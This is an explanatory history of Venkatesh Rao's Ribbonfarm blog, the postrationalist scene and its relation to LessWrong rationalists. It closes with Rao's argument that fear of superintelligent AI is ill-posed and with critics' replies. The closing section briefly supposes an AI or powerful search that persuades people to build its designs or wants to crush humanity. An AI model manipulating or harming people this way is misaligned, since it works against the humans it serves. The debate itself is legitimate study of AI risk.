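# Ribbonfarm and postrationalism: Venkatesh Rao and the LessWrong rationalist community

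## From 2007 to 2014: how Ribbonfarm came to be called postrationalist

Ribbonfarm was a blog of essays on technology, organizations, decision-making, culture and other subjects, which the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao ran from July 2007 to November 2024. Rao and various guest writers published 1,133 posts, according to Ribbonfarm's archive. The blog had many readers in the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around the website LessWrong and took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Rao was never a member, but some people who were leaving the movement or broadening it gathered around his blog, and from 2014 both they and Ribbonfarm were called "postrationalist". Postrationalists are a loose group, partly made up of former rationalists, who still use rationalist tools but think that ritual, narrative, the body and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully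 put into words) also matter.

### The rationalist community and Bayes' rule

The rationalist community is slightly older than Ribbonfarm. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky launched Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human judgment. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and started it with his old posts, according to a history of the site on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. He arranged the posts into thematic series, "the Sequences", which became the community's founding texts. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander began contributing regularly soon afterwards. Around 2013 Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong declined until its relaunch in 2017.

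The rationalists worried about AI early on. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, among the movement's defining interests, along with cognitive bias and Bayesian reasoning. In *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay on the movement's writing, Sheon Han recalls its bloggers as "very, very concerned about AI".

Rationalists in this sense can be defined by their method or by their social ties. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, describes rationality as updating on evidence so that one's map better matches the territory, then using the map to get what one values. Alexander preferred a social definition. In a 2016 passage reproduced on LessWrong's page about the movement, he described people who met through the site and went on to befriend, work with and date each other, a tribe united by culture more than by doctrine.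 Neither definition has much to do with the philosophical doctrine that reason, more than the senses, is the source of knowledge.

The method centers on Bayes' rule, a mathematical rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and evidence then turns up that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 10 are true and 990 are false. If the evidence appears for half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones, it appears for 5 true claims and 49.5 false ones. A claim with this evidence therefore has a 5 in 54.5 chance of being true, or about 9%. The calculation is quicker with odds, since multiplying 1 to 99 by ten gives 10 to 99. Many people would guess a far higher number, because they notice the strong evidence and easily forget the low starting chance. A second, independent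 piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to about 50%.

Nobody in this story disputes the arithmetic, but it first takes judgment to state the claim precisely enough to have a probability, to choose the 1%, and to decide that the evidence is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false.

### A recipe for failure

Rao worked differently, taking an idea from a book or a television show and applying it to one case after another. The best example is his *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010), which introduced many readers to *Seeing Like a State* by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott had studied how states tried to settle nomads and other mobile peoples, and came to see these efforts as attempts to make a society "legible", meaning simple enough for officials to see from above, tax, conscript from and keep from rebelling.

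Rao boiled the book down to a recipe with seven steps. Scott's first example, "scientific" forestry in early modern Germany, follows it closely:

1. A planner looks at a complex and confusing reality. Here it is a wild forest of many species.
2. The planner fails to understand how it works. The state wanted revenue, so its surveyors attended to acreage, yield and market value and to nothing else.
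3. The planner puts this failure down to the irrationality of the thing itself. The forest looks like a mess.
4. The planner imagines what the thing ought to look like, starting from a blank slate: orderly stands of the highest-yielding trees.
5. The planner argues that the simplicity and order of this vision are what make it rational. Hence "scientific" forestry.
6. The planner uses authority to impose the vision and destroys the old reality where necessary. Uniform stands gradually replace the mixed forest.
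7. The vision fails. The new forest suffers the troubles of monoculture, because what the planner had cleared away as disorder had been doing work.

Rao thought that planners mostly want to improve people's lives. He conjectured that they are tempted by relief from the anxiety that apparent chaos causes. He based this on an anecdote about brain scans, in which a researcher advised against showing a subject random visual noise as a neutral first image because brains search frantically for order in it.

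He also conceded that imposed order can have benefits. Standard time zones and the metric system overrode local arrangements that had worked well, but railways, airlines and long-distance trade needed them. He objected that reformers never weigh such benefits against the drawbacks. Convinced that they have found what is best for everyone, they don't notice the drawbacks or the shift of power from local people to the center. When a reader commented that government is itself an unreadable mess, Rao replied that it ought to be. He borrowed a principle from control theory that a controller must be roughly as complex as what it controls. A tidy government of an untidy country would therefore worry him more.

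At the end of the essay, Rao pointed readers who wanted the corporate version to the Gervais Principle, a series he had begun in 2009 and named after Ricky Gervais, co-creator of the sitcom *The Office*. Rao read the show as a theory of the firm. "Sociopaths" are at the top, and they see the organization for what it is and use it. "Losers" are at the bottom, and they have made a poor economic bargain and know it. The "Clueless" are the middle managers, who believe in the company. In his account, the official chart is the legible part of the organization, but it explains little about who gets promoted and why.

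The same essay mentioned a book in progress that these ideas had shaped, *Tempo* (2011), about how people make decisions. In Rao's account, people decide from inside a story they are already acting out, rather than by choosing from a list of options at a single moment, as in the textbook model. The story begins with exploration, reaches a turning point with an organizing insight, and ends in a hard push to finish. The right move depends on timing and on how far along the story is.

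### Where the two methods conflict

Rao and the rationalists agreed on the basic error. Rao thought planners' big mistake was to project their own failure to understand the forest onto the forest itself and call it irrational. Yudkowsky had criticized the same habit in the Sequences as the "mind projection fallacy", a term he took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Rao also told a commenter that better thinking could reduce failures of this kind, a view that would have been ordinary on LessWrong.

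Rao and the rationalists differed over what better thinking consists of. A Bayesian forester could update flawlessly on acreage, yield and price and still ruin the forest, because updating only shifts probability among possibilities that someone has already listed. A rationalist can answer that the forester should give some weight to having missed something important, and should plant a trial plot before felling the rest. That is a good answer, and Rao had partly anticipated it. He considered "choice architecture", the behavioral economists' practice of arranging options to steer people toward better decisions, and saw it as the old paternalism under "a thin coat of caution and empirical experimentation". He thought that a forest is easier to understand by walking among the trees than by hovering above them, and a forester who plants trial plots is still looking from above.

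In the comments he went further and called behavioral economics a case of high modernist authoritarianism (Scott's term for the planners' outlook), saying that its practitioners insist on seeing people through a narrow model of calculation. He allowed that they had shed some light on certain kinds of stupidity. Overcoming Bias had set out to popularize research on cognitive bias, so the criticism could also apply to the rationalists, though Rao did not name them. He did not openly argue against their use of probability until much later.

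A Bayesian could object in return that Rao gathers cases that fit his pattern, and a pattern that fits everything is weak evidence for anything. To say that forced simplification leads to ruin, one needs to know how often it works as well as how often it fails, just as the sum above requires both the 5 and the 49.5. Rao extended the recipe to the British remaking of caste in India while admitting that he did not know whether the history was right, and to the fall of Rome while still reading Gibbon. Marcio Baraco, a reader who had lived for more than ten years in Brasília, the planned capital often used as an example of failure, wrote in to say that life there was rather pleasant. Baraco explained that visitors report seeing nobody walking in the streets because they look for pedestrians beside the cars, while the residents are crossing the grass a few meters away. Baraco thought Scott had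 done to Brasília exactly what Scott accused the planners of doing.

Many people used both methods. The legibility essay gives a careful Bayesian another reason to distrust a neat model, but it doesn't discuss what to do with the numbers once the model is sound.

### Evidence of shared readers

Rao drove across the United States meeting readers and noted what else they read. His guide to the blog's surroundings, *The Greater Ribbonfarm Cultural Region* (Rao, 2012), lists Less Wrong first among the frequent answers, before Hacker News and the comic strip xkcd. In August 2011, a commenter signing as gwern, the name Gwern Branwen used as a prolific contributor to LessWrong, left a long comment on the legibility essay. It sorted the Byzantine Empire into legible parts, such as taxes and court ceremony, and illegible ones, such as diplomacy and military strategy. Ribbonfarm's audience was small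 then, with about 3,300 feed subscribers according to its roundup for the first half of 2011, after one essay had gone viral.

Later testimony is stronger but less tied to those years. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, writes that his readership overlapped significantly with the community from the beginning. Han lists "legibility" among the rationalist watchwords that have spread to Silicon Valley at large, calls it the worst case of a good idea being used lazily, and cites Rao's reading list as a guide to the books this world shares. These are recollections and impressions, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap. Some rationalists probably also took "legibility" directly from Scott. Still, the accounts from both sides agree.

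### Two maps

Rao's February 2012 guide was a map, which he put on a permanent page titled "You Are Here". It showed blogs and subcultures as a landscape, with a watershed between people who think in terms of abundance and those who think in terms of scarcity. Ribbonfarm lay mostly on the scarcity side, and so, to one reader's surprise, did the startups. Rao called the view an "Egocentric Projection" because it exaggerated the space he thought he occupied. He placed the rationalists nearby. When a reader asked why the writer Nassim Taleb had no territory, Rao answered that it obviously lay "past Less Wrong prairies in Kahnemannville". Daniel Kahneman's research on biases was a mainstay of behavioral economics, so Rao was grouping LessWrong with the field he had criticized in 2010.

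Alexander published his own map, with the rationalists in the middle, on 5 September 2014. Slate Star Codex's *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map* drew the community as a fantasy continent whose cities were blogs, people and organizations. Alexander sized them by web traffic or follower counts where he had them and by "wild guess" where he did not. Effective altruism had an island and fiction had a peninsula. A "Giant Wall Which Must Never Be Removed" separated social justice from neoreaction, an anti-democratic current that had grown up near the rationalists. Places outside the community that exchanged ideas with it appeared around the edge. Anders Sandberg, in *Maps of mindspace*, read nearness on the map as similarity. Galef (2013), in *A map of Bay Area memespace*, one of Alexander's models, had instead drawn lines of influence. Alexander did not list Rao's map among his models, but he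 put the two in the same tradition in a later post on Slate Star Codex.

One region was called postrationality, and it included Ribbonfarm. A reader commenting on Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Postrationality: An Oral History* remembers the others there: David Chapman, author of the online book *Meaningness*; Kevin Simler, who blogged at Melting Asphalt and had been writing guest posts for Ribbonfarm since 2012; and Darcey Riley's blog, A Wizard's Word.

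Alexander's post did not explain the name. One reader asked what the postrationality movement was, and another suggested "Insane?" A third read the "About" pages of the sites on the map and still had no idea. A fourth read all of "Yearly Cider" (an anagram of Darcey Riley) and found nothing that people on LessWrong did not already believe. So many people asked that Riley wrote a series of posts in reply. The same commenter on Worley's history quotes a passage in which Riley credits the word to Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk and takes the blame for its having come to mean this cluster of blogs. One of Alexander's puzzled commenters had also connected the word only with Newsome. Worley, who belonged to a reading circle in Berkeley, also speaks of having coined the term. But Worley dates the circle's beginnings to 2014 or 2015 and, when reminded of Riley's posts, admitted forgetting them. Riley's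 account is the better one because it dates from the time.

The boundary between rationalist and postrationalist blogs stayed loose. Star's *List of Blogs*, a community directory last substantially updated in 2017, lists Melting Asphalt under "General Rationality and Philosophy", the same section as Slate Star Codex. People who adopted the postrationalist label described it in ways that left plenty of room for overlap. In *a postrationalist syllabus*, eigenrobot says the aim is to broaden and refine the idea of rationality, not to reject it.

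Rao did not choose the word "postrationalist". He had his own map redrawn a year after Alexander's, and in the comments on *The Greater Ribbonfarm Cultural Region 2015* he described it as a map of the conversations he was having and their themes, whether or not they reached the blog. Alexander's map sorted people, and far more of them read it than read Rao's. Rao recalls that after Ribbonfarm appeared in the postrationalist corner of Alexander's map, that part of the blogosphere got a reputation as the place to go for anyone who had outgrown rationalism or was curious about what lay beyond it.

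## From 2014 to 2024: former rationalists gather around Ribbonfarm and on Twitter

When Alexander published his map, Ribbonfarm was turning from one man's blog into a shared one. *For New Readers*, a guide to the blog's archive, calls 2013 to 2018 the collaborative era. Kevin Simler wrote about startups and social status, and Sarah Perry, who already had a blog called The View from Hell, became a regular co-writer. Some guests came from the rationalist community, and Rao names Jacob Falkovich and David Manheim among them. Readers could also meet at Refactor Camp, which ran from 2012 to 2019. In his farewell post, *Ribbonfarm is Retiring* (2024), Rao counted a few dozen contributors and a "little subculture of a few hundreds" around the blog.

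Ribbonfarm's readers certainly included people leaving rationalism. It is harder to say whether the blog started postrationalism, hosted it, or was just something postrationalists read.

### A reading circle in Berkeley

Gordon Seidoh Worley's oral history began as a talk, *A Short History of Postrationality*, given about ten years after the events. Worley remembers the story starting at a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015, where Worley, Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii had a long conversation about Robert Kegan, a psychologist who thinks adults can keep developing through distinct stages in how they make sense of the world. The conversation led to a book club that met every two or three weeks.

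The group's practical complaint was that rationality did not seem to make people better at life, as Yudkowsky had hoped it would. In a 2011 letter to the LessWrong group in New York, which the anonymous essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) quotes, he described his vision as "Through rationality we shall become awesome", and he wanted members to invent and test systematic methods for achieving it. Many of the circle's friends had since taken workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organization that taught rationality as a skill, but as far as Worley could see, they were no better at reaching their goals.

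The circle decided that the missing ingredient was practice, since a person can reason out a good plan and still fail to follow it. It mostly read books about learning by doing. *The Inner Game of Tennis* is a sports manual that Worley considers a Zen book in disguise. Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, about improvised theater, has a chapter on masks and trance, in which actors let a character take them over. The members also read two books by Kegan and worked through the manual for his "subject-object interview", interviewing each other to find out which stage they had reached. They read Ribbonfarm and David Chapman's *Meaningness* as well.

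Ribbonfarm comes last on Worley's list, but Worley says that, unlike the books, it put the circle in touch with a larger group of people who had reached similar ideas without going through LessWrong. The Berkeley scene later fell apart as its members got on with their lives, and by then the wider conversation around Ribbonfarm had largely moved to Twitter. A commenter on the talk thought Chapman was the closest postrationalist equivalent to Yudkowsky, but called Rao "by far the more successful intellectual scene-creator".

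Worley also reports getting the circle to use the word "postrationality", with the shift from modernism to postmodernism in mind, although the word was not new.

The complaint about CFAR is weak evidence that rationality training fails, because it rests on how a few friends' lives looked from the outside, with no comparison to similar people who had skipped the workshops. The circle did not test its own alternative either. When a listener asked whether the members had measured their success, Worley said no, but roughly estimated that an ordinary day had gone from a three or four out of ten to a nine. Worley credited much of the improvement to Buddhism, and said the postrationalist reading had led there. One person's recollection of fifteen years is not enough to separate the effects of Buddhism, the reading, and getting older.

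### Sarah Perry's theory of ritual

*What Is Ritual?* (Perry, 2015) is the essay that postrationalists most often cite as typical of their thinking. In it, Perry asked why people in every culture give up time, food, money and comfort for no visible gain. She assumed that such behavior probably does something useful and tried to work out what, whereas a skeptic might put it down to superstition.

Half of her answer is costly signaling, an idea from evolutionary biology. A signal that is hard to produce is more likely to be accurate. For example, only a healthy peacock can sustain a large tail. Similarly, people who sacrifice a lot for a group give better evidence of loyalty than people who only say they are loyal.

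The other half came from a study of communes by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, through rules such as food prohibitions and sexual restrictions, lasted longer than those that demanded less. Secular communes survived poorly no matter how much they demanded. Perry concluded that to foster cooperation, a ritual must both demand sacrifice and produce a certain state of mind, which can be anything from trance to shared fear.

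She then turned to the modern West. An arraignment, the hearing at which a court formally charges a prisoner, conveys little information, but it occupies a grand courtroom and takes the time of a judge and two attorneys, in honor of justice. People who run for charity could send money instead, but the discomfort of running gives them and their donors a sense of commitment. In a study of Parkinson's disease, a placebo that patients thought cost $1,500 relieved symptoms better than one they thought cost $100. Perry concluded that the human order "is a ritual order, not a rational one".

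Much of this would have suited Overcoming Bias, where Robin Hanson also often looked for the hidden function of customs that fail at their official purpose. Perry disagreed with the rationalists about what people should examine. She argued that a ritual's purpose, mechanism or history is partly hidden from the participants, and that declining to question a sacred story can be one of the sacrifices they make. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) describes a rationalist culture in which no topic was off-limits. If Perry is right, such a community may destroy something that holds groups together and notice only later, as Rao's planner did when he cleared the forest floor.

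The theory has weak points. The commune study found a correlation, and religious communes may differ from secular ones in many ways besides the states of mind they induce. Perry's definition is also very broad. By the end of the essay it covers money, education, veganism and her own sport of fencing, and it is hard to think of a custom that would count against it. She knew that definitions of this kind are risky, and opened with William James's warning against looking for the essence of religion, but she thought a tidy model would still be useful.

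Two details connect Perry to the people who argued about rationality in the previous decade. She refers to Will Newsome, one of the two people whom Darcey Riley credited with the word "postrationality", as her colleague. She also begins *Ritual Epistemology*, another Ribbonfarm essay, by supposing that her readers have probably heard of the rationalist community, which she characterizes partly by its "almost fanatical devotion to Bayes' rule". Her audience therefore probably included some rationalists.

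### Chapman's metarationality and eigenrobot's canon

David Chapman gave the scene its most developed theory. He uses the word "metarationality" for judging when and how to use a formal system of reasoning. Chapman is interested in the judgments people have to make before they apply a formula like Bayes' rule, including whether probability is the right tool. He thinks no further formula can settle these questions, because the same questions would arise about that formula. *A bridge to meta-rationality vs civilizational collapse*, his best-known essay among postrationalists, combines a model of how individuals develop intellectually with a history of how institutions failed in the twentieth century. Worley regards metarationality and postrationality as two names for the same thing.

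In the syllabus, eigenrobot calls Perry the most important postrationalist writer and ranks Chapman second for influence. The "core canon" consists of Perry's ritual essay, Chapman's *Bridge*, a short post by Hanson, the whole of Alexander's Slate Star Codex, and the work of a pseudonymous writer. Hanson was never a postrationalist, according to eigenrobot, and Alexander does not seem to consider himself one.

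Perry's essay is the only one of the five that appeared on Ribbonfarm. The syllabus doesn't mention Rao or include his essay on legibility, although the longer reading list includes Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. For eigenrobot, at least, Ribbonfarm mattered because Perry wrote there. The syllabus is one reader's ranking, and a playful one, since eigenrobot opens it by declaring that postrationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist". But it is a useful check on Worley's commenter, who put Rao at the center. Rao seems to have contributed more by bringing people together than by supplying their doctrine.

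### The move to Twitter

LessWrong regulars were still puzzled by metarationality in 2017, when someone posted a reading list on the subject to the site. The list and the suggestions under it included *Seeing Like a State*, with Rao's essay as a summary of the book, and work by Perry. One reader had never heard of any of it, and another finished the post without knowing what "metarationality" meant.

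By then the conversation was moving to Twitter, and social activity around the blog was declining. Perry stopped writing for Ribbonfarm in early 2019, and Refactor Camp ended the same year. Postrationalists on Twitter jokingly called their network "this part of Twitter", or TPOT. It had no formal membership or clear boundary. Burton found that Twitter's follow suggestions helped connect them with older rationalists, and that people continued their conversations privately in group chats and on Discord servers. The pandemic strengthened these ties. She lists Rao, Perry and Chapman as the scene's leading bloggers, but pseudonymous accounts got much of the attention. One of them, Eigenrobot, had 43,000 followers in 2023, more than a hundred times the number of people Rao remembers in the subculture around his blog.

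Burton's interviews explain some of the appeal. Tyler Alterman had been director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He compared working there to a vitamin deficiency. He had put aside friendship and creativity as irrational, and thought the loss was necessary for thinking clearly. Then depression and a stress-related illness left him unable to work, and he came to see that he needed what he had given up. Another former employee, who was not named, had found the work thrilling at first but later felt that it made people less vibrant. Arguments about probability would not have addressed either person's reasons for leaving. Burton chose them for an article on disillusionment, which does not include people who stayed on happily.

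People in the new scene tried meditation, Tarot, religious ritual and "shadow work", a form of psychological self-examination with spiritual overtones. Rationalists had experimented with ritual too. In 2018 Burton attended their Secular Solstice in New York, where the organizers put out battery-operated candles one by one to symbolize the end of superstition, until one would not go out. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, told her that postrationalists approach religion as they might a recreational drug, to see where it takes them.

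Sargeant's remark exposes a problem in Perry's theory. Perry explains rituals by what they do for a group, so she can set aside whether any god exists. But her evidence suggests that the effect depends on participants finding the experience undeniably true, so anyone who takes up a ritual for its social benefits is unlikely to get them. Burton reports that Perry hoped people might isolate the "micronutrients" in ritual and supply them by other means, but the secular communes in the study give little reason to think this would work.

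### Whether postrationalism has a thesis

In December 2020 Yudkowsky made fun of people who complained that critics had failed to summarize the postrationalist thesis. He asked what thesis they meant, since postrationalists were "way too post to have a shared thesis".

*Why I'm Not A Postrat* is hostile to postrationalism but disagrees with him. Its anonymous writer identifies three ideas that make up most of postrationalism. Postrationalists think that being rational can require irrational beliefs; they doubt that thought or physics has universal laws; and they object, on more or less Buddhist grounds, to LessWrong's gloom and utilitarian flavor.

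The essay illustrates the first idea with an argument by Sonya Mann that true beliefs are useful only where people act on them and suffer if they are wrong. Everywhere else, people do better to believe whatever is most advantageous, including whatever is in fashion. Someone who sorts beliefs correctly into these two groups will therefore outcompete someone who always insists on the facts. The argument targets Yudkowsky's view that knowing the truth and succeeding in life go closely together. But to sort beliefs well, a person has to know in advance which ones will matter, and that takes an accurate picture of the world. A mistaken belief that is harmless today may determine a vote or a medical choice in ten years.

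The anonymous essayist also uses legibility to explain why the thesis is so hard to find. If states control what they can read, people who distrust authority have a reason to become unreadable. They stay ironic, leave conclusions unstated and let others guess when they are serious. This may well describe some of TPOT, but it is useless as a defense against Yudkowsky because outsiders can't tell whether people are hiding a thesis or don't have one.

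Worley tried to state the difference openly. *Outline of Metarationality* proposed that it lay in epistemic circularity, the problem that people can't justify their most basic beliefs without relying on other beliefs that need justifying in turn. A reader answered that Yudkowsky had already dealt with this problem in one of his essays, and asked what Worley disagreed with there. Worley replied that there was nothing in particular.

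Other rationalists make a more general version of this objection. They argue that Yudkowsky defined rationality as whatever wins, so if meditation or ritual works, it was part of rationality all along. In the talk, Worley accepts that such a definition is possible but says that it doesn't describe how rationalists behave. Worley thinks the typical rationalist is secretly a logical positivist. On Worley's reading, the logical positivists, a philosophical movement of the early twentieth century, hoped to build a complete and accurate account of the world from first principles. Worley says that rationalists will deny believing this but act as if it were true, trusting that a good enough map can replace the territory.

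That is a claim about other people's unspoken assumptions, and Worley admits to psychologizing. One commenter doubted that it mattered much, since high-school mathematics carried on as before after Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The commenter added that a flaw in the scientific account of the world is no reason to prefer an old religion's. Worley agreed that the flaw is usually harmless, but not for anyone trying to prove that an AI system is aligned with human flourishing. Such a proof requires formalizing concepts that people normally leave vague, because humans share the assumptions behind them and a machine may not. This is a better argument than the one about secret positivists, since it identifies a task on which the two approaches could lead to different results. Rationalists who work on AI would reply that they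 noticed the difficulty long ago.

Worley worries most that people who never learned to reason carefully can also call themselves postrationalists, and that outsiders will struggle to tell "integrate your understanding into your body" from plain anti-intellectualism. Worley soon regretted the word for this reason, and thinks people need to go through a rationalist stage before they can usefully move beyond it. Worley also borrows Chapman's account of how subcultures decay, in which enthusiasts create a scene, a larger crowd comes to enjoy it, and opportunists then exploit both. By the time of the talk, Worley thought the community had grown too big and scattered to be a single group.

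Yudkowsky was mostly right that postrationalists have no shared thesis. Perry has a theory of ritual and Chapman has a theory of formal systems, and a person could accept either and reject the other. Postrationalists share something closer to a set of interests and a dissatisfaction, which is enough to form a scene but leaves opponents little to refute.

### Friends with footnotes

Rao took little part in these arguments. In *EA Safety* (2026), where he finally set out his case against the movement, he calls his rationalist friends "friends with footnotes". He likes them and thinks their integrity equals or exceeds his own, but he rejects their basic ideas and feels no duty to defend them or to argue in private. For years the disagreement went no further than some friendly trolling, part of it by Perry. Rationalist bloggers often begin a post with an "epistemic status", a line saying how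 confident they are, and Perry once gave hers as "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane." Rao thinks this probably describes his own usual state.

Rao suspects that the rationalists, if they notice him, see an avuncular "clown in a postrat box" who is sometimes annoying and mostly harmless. He used to feel much the same about them. The relationship became lopsided as they built institutions and he kept blogging.

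Rao's farewell post does not mention rationalists or postrationalists. In it, he attributes Ribbonfarm's social years to his own energy for curating other people's writing, a lively public internet, and low interest rates, which he thinks paid for the free distribution that blogs enjoyed. If he had set out to found a movement, he would probably have mentioned it. Given this omission, Worley's account, and the guest list, Ribbonfarm's part in postrationalism is best described as a meeting place, at least until 2019. The blog anticipated some postrationalist themes, especially in the legibility essay, but Worley's circle had its own books and grievance and would probably have formed without Ribbonfarm.

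From 2019 Rao wrote in a more private style. He stopped trying for viral posts after January 2020 and quit posting actively on Twitter when Elon Musk took it over in 2022. He had already coined the term "cozyweb" for the newsletters, chat servers and private groups to which he and many of his readers were retreating. Ribbonfarm stopped publishing on 13 November 2024, his fiftieth birthday. In 2026 Rao announced in *Ribbonfarm Resurrected* that he had rebuilt it as a static museum with an AI curator.

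## From 2021 onward: Rao's argument that special fear of AI is ill-posed, and the replies

Rao mostly left the arguments about postrationalism to others, but he was blunt about AI. In "Mediocre Computing", a series in the newsletter he now calls Contraptions, he attacked the rationalists' greatest worry, which was that an AI much more intelligent than people might pursue goals of its own, and that nobody knew how to "align" such goals with human interests. Rao agreed that AI could do great harm, but he denied that the harm would be of a new kind, and he thought most people who feared it could not say coherently what they were afraid of.

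### Artificial time

Rao began by offering an alternative picture of AI in *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence* (May 2021). He proposed thinking of AI as "Artificial Time", stored experience that people can attach to their own minds. His main example was Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand at chess in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, but he had grown up playing against chess programs and had absorbed some of the experience stored in them. In that sense, Rao thought Carlsen was the older player, perhaps 200 years old, though Rao admitted making up the number.

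The idea depends on the difference between training a model, which takes enormous computers and vast amounts of data, and running it, which a cheap device can often do. A person can therefore use centuries of digested experience without living through it. Rao, then 46, expected a good writing assistant to let him write like someone aged 1,046. In this picture, AI adds to its users' experience and does not create a higher kind of mind.

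Rao himself pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero discarded human experience and learned by playing against itself. A machine with a thousand years' practice at breaking into computers would be dangerous whether or not a person was working with it, and calling its advantage time instead of intelligence would not make it safer.

In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, a Twitter thread that linked to the essay, Rao compared believers in superintelligence to alchemists. He credited them with inspiring talented people at OpenAI and DeepMind, but thought the alchemy had started to hide the chemistry. His complaint was essentially about "Clever people overestimating the importance of cleverness in the grand scheme of things".

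### Salamanders and bus schedules

Rao made the full argument in 2022 in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, which compared special fear of AI to fear of ghosts or hell. He granted that drones may kill more efficiently than missiles, that a bad software update may disable a whole fleet of Teslas, and that trading algorithms may lose billions. He put these risks in the same class as collapsing bridges, chemical pollution and nuclear weapons, and noted that nuclear weapons can end the world. In his sense, a risk of any size is ordinary if engineers can manage it with the kinds of methods they already use.

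Rao rejected only the fears that rest on "hyperanthropomorphic projection", his name for crediting machines with "super" versions of human traits that people barely understand in themselves. He called sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence pseudo-traits. Borrowing from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he classed most talk about them as nonsense in the technical sense of being grammatical but meaningless, like "Water is triangular". Rao compared the AI debate to sailing with an old chart that has dragons marked on it. A sailor who packs a spear for the dragons may find it useful against a shark, but any effort spent casting a spell on the spear was wasted. He did think that terms such as "sentience" refer loosely to something real, and that careful philosophers such as Ned Block manage to use them in narrower senses.

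For a firmer starting point, Rao turned to Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like for a bat to be a bat. A creature has experience of its own if there is something it is like to be that creature. Rao shortened "something it is like to be" to "SIILTBness" and assumed, without argument, that every animal from the salamander up has it. In his account, a special fear of AI requires both that there be something it is like to be the machine and that the machine's experience have "hyperness", a richer connection with reality than human experience has in at least one respect. He thought nearly everyone argued about hyperness without first establishing that the machine would have experience.

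To explore whether a computer could have experience, Rao imagined someone replacing a salamander's neurons, one by one, with silicon circuits that do the same work. He called the result the Salamander of Theseus, after the ship whose owners replace every plank. He compared it with a robot salamander that is built all at once and behaves in much the same way. Both might have experience, or neither, or only the one that used to be an animal. Rao found no good reason why experience must be lost or gained during the replacement, and none why it could not be, so he left the possibility open. He chose a salamander because salamanders aren't clever. If they have experience, then experience has little to do with intelligence, and making a machine more intelligent will not give it experience.

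Rao argued that a rising number does not prove that a vague trait like intelligence is rising with it. He was answering people who infer, from a program that looks further ahead in Go than any human, that intelligence can keep rising past the human level. His example was a printed bus schedule, which "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead, so by that measure anyone who can't memorize it is less intelligent than a sheet of paper. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that when roadworks divert the bus, the schedule is wrong and can't correct itself, while a Go program responds to whatever its opponent does. Rao's warning about numbers is still fair, but people worry about AI because it can respond to the unexpected.

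Rao then asked how a machine might come to have experience. He thought "situatedness" and "embodiment" would help. A situated machine has a place in space and time, with a boundary between it and everything else, and an embodied one has a material body that it tries to protect or perpetuate. Infants have both. Their senses are confused at first, but behind the confusion is a real world whose structure they can discover. They can touch what is near, move around what is farther away, and only look at the moon, and so they learn to tell themselves apart from the world. Rao called such experience "worldlike".

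GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, learned from text scraped from the internet. Rao wrote that this text "isn't about anything, the way an infant's visual field is about the world". He thought such a model might at best have something like a surreal dream. It could then be dangerous in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is, but there would be nothing "super" about it. He likened a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the color blue.

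Rao concluded that "alignment" was not a distinct problem. He argued that a machine with no experience has no intentions to align, except in the sense that a person aligns a thermostat by setting it to 68 degrees. He allowed that a real alignment problem might arise if engineers gave an AI worldlike experience, perhaps through a robot body, and then scaled it up in every respect. He thought this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

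He gave little reason for this estimate, although by then his conclusion depended on it. His philosophical argument showed, at most, that a language model of 2022 was the wrong sort of thing to fear. Whether anyone would build an AI that did warrant fear depended on engineering and money.

### Replies from LessWrong and the EA Forum

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, challenged Rao on this gap. If a powerful AI needs a robot body, he argued on LessWrong, then sooner or later people will train one in a robot body, and the case for worrying is unchanged. He asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would not be able to. Byrnes disagreed with all three. He expected machines that could run the same algorithms as the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, but a hundred times faster, and copy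 themselves instantly. Only paying subscribers could comment on Rao's newsletter, so another reader copied Byrnes's questions to the comments under the essay.

Rao replied that even his own route to such an AI was full of unlikely steps. If someone did build one, he thought, the task would again be ordinary risk management, closer to "aligning" with sharks or with the virus that causes Covid-19. He also argued that the world is so difficult that an agent with a hundred times more computing power than a human would not be a hundred times more effective. He suspected that the returns to computing power level off and that humans are already near the limit, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter. This argument is stronger than the one about experience because evidence could count for or against it.

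Another commenter asked why a machine can beat every human at chess but not at politics, war or conquest. The essay contains a partial answer, since Rao noted that Go is a closed world consisting only of the board. Politics is not closed in this way, so the players have to work out what matters. But that makes politics hard for people too, and a machine would only have to be better at it than they are.

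Most of the critics denied that experience has anything to do with the danger. When someone shared *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* on the EA Forum, a commenter argued that a powerful enough search is dangerous even if there is nothing it is like to be a search process. Suppose a computer could simulate the effects of every possible industrial robot and pick the design that came closest to some target. That design would be extremely good at reaching the target and, if necessary, at persuading people to build it. No real computer could search that much blindly, so it would need intelligence, which the commenter defined as the ability to find an answer without trying everything. Ryle's complaint does not apply to this definition, because it is about efficiency. The commenter gave the real-life example of evolution, which has no mind and still produces deadly viruses. Rao had used a virus to make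 alignment look ordinary, but a virus can also do enormous damage without having any experience.

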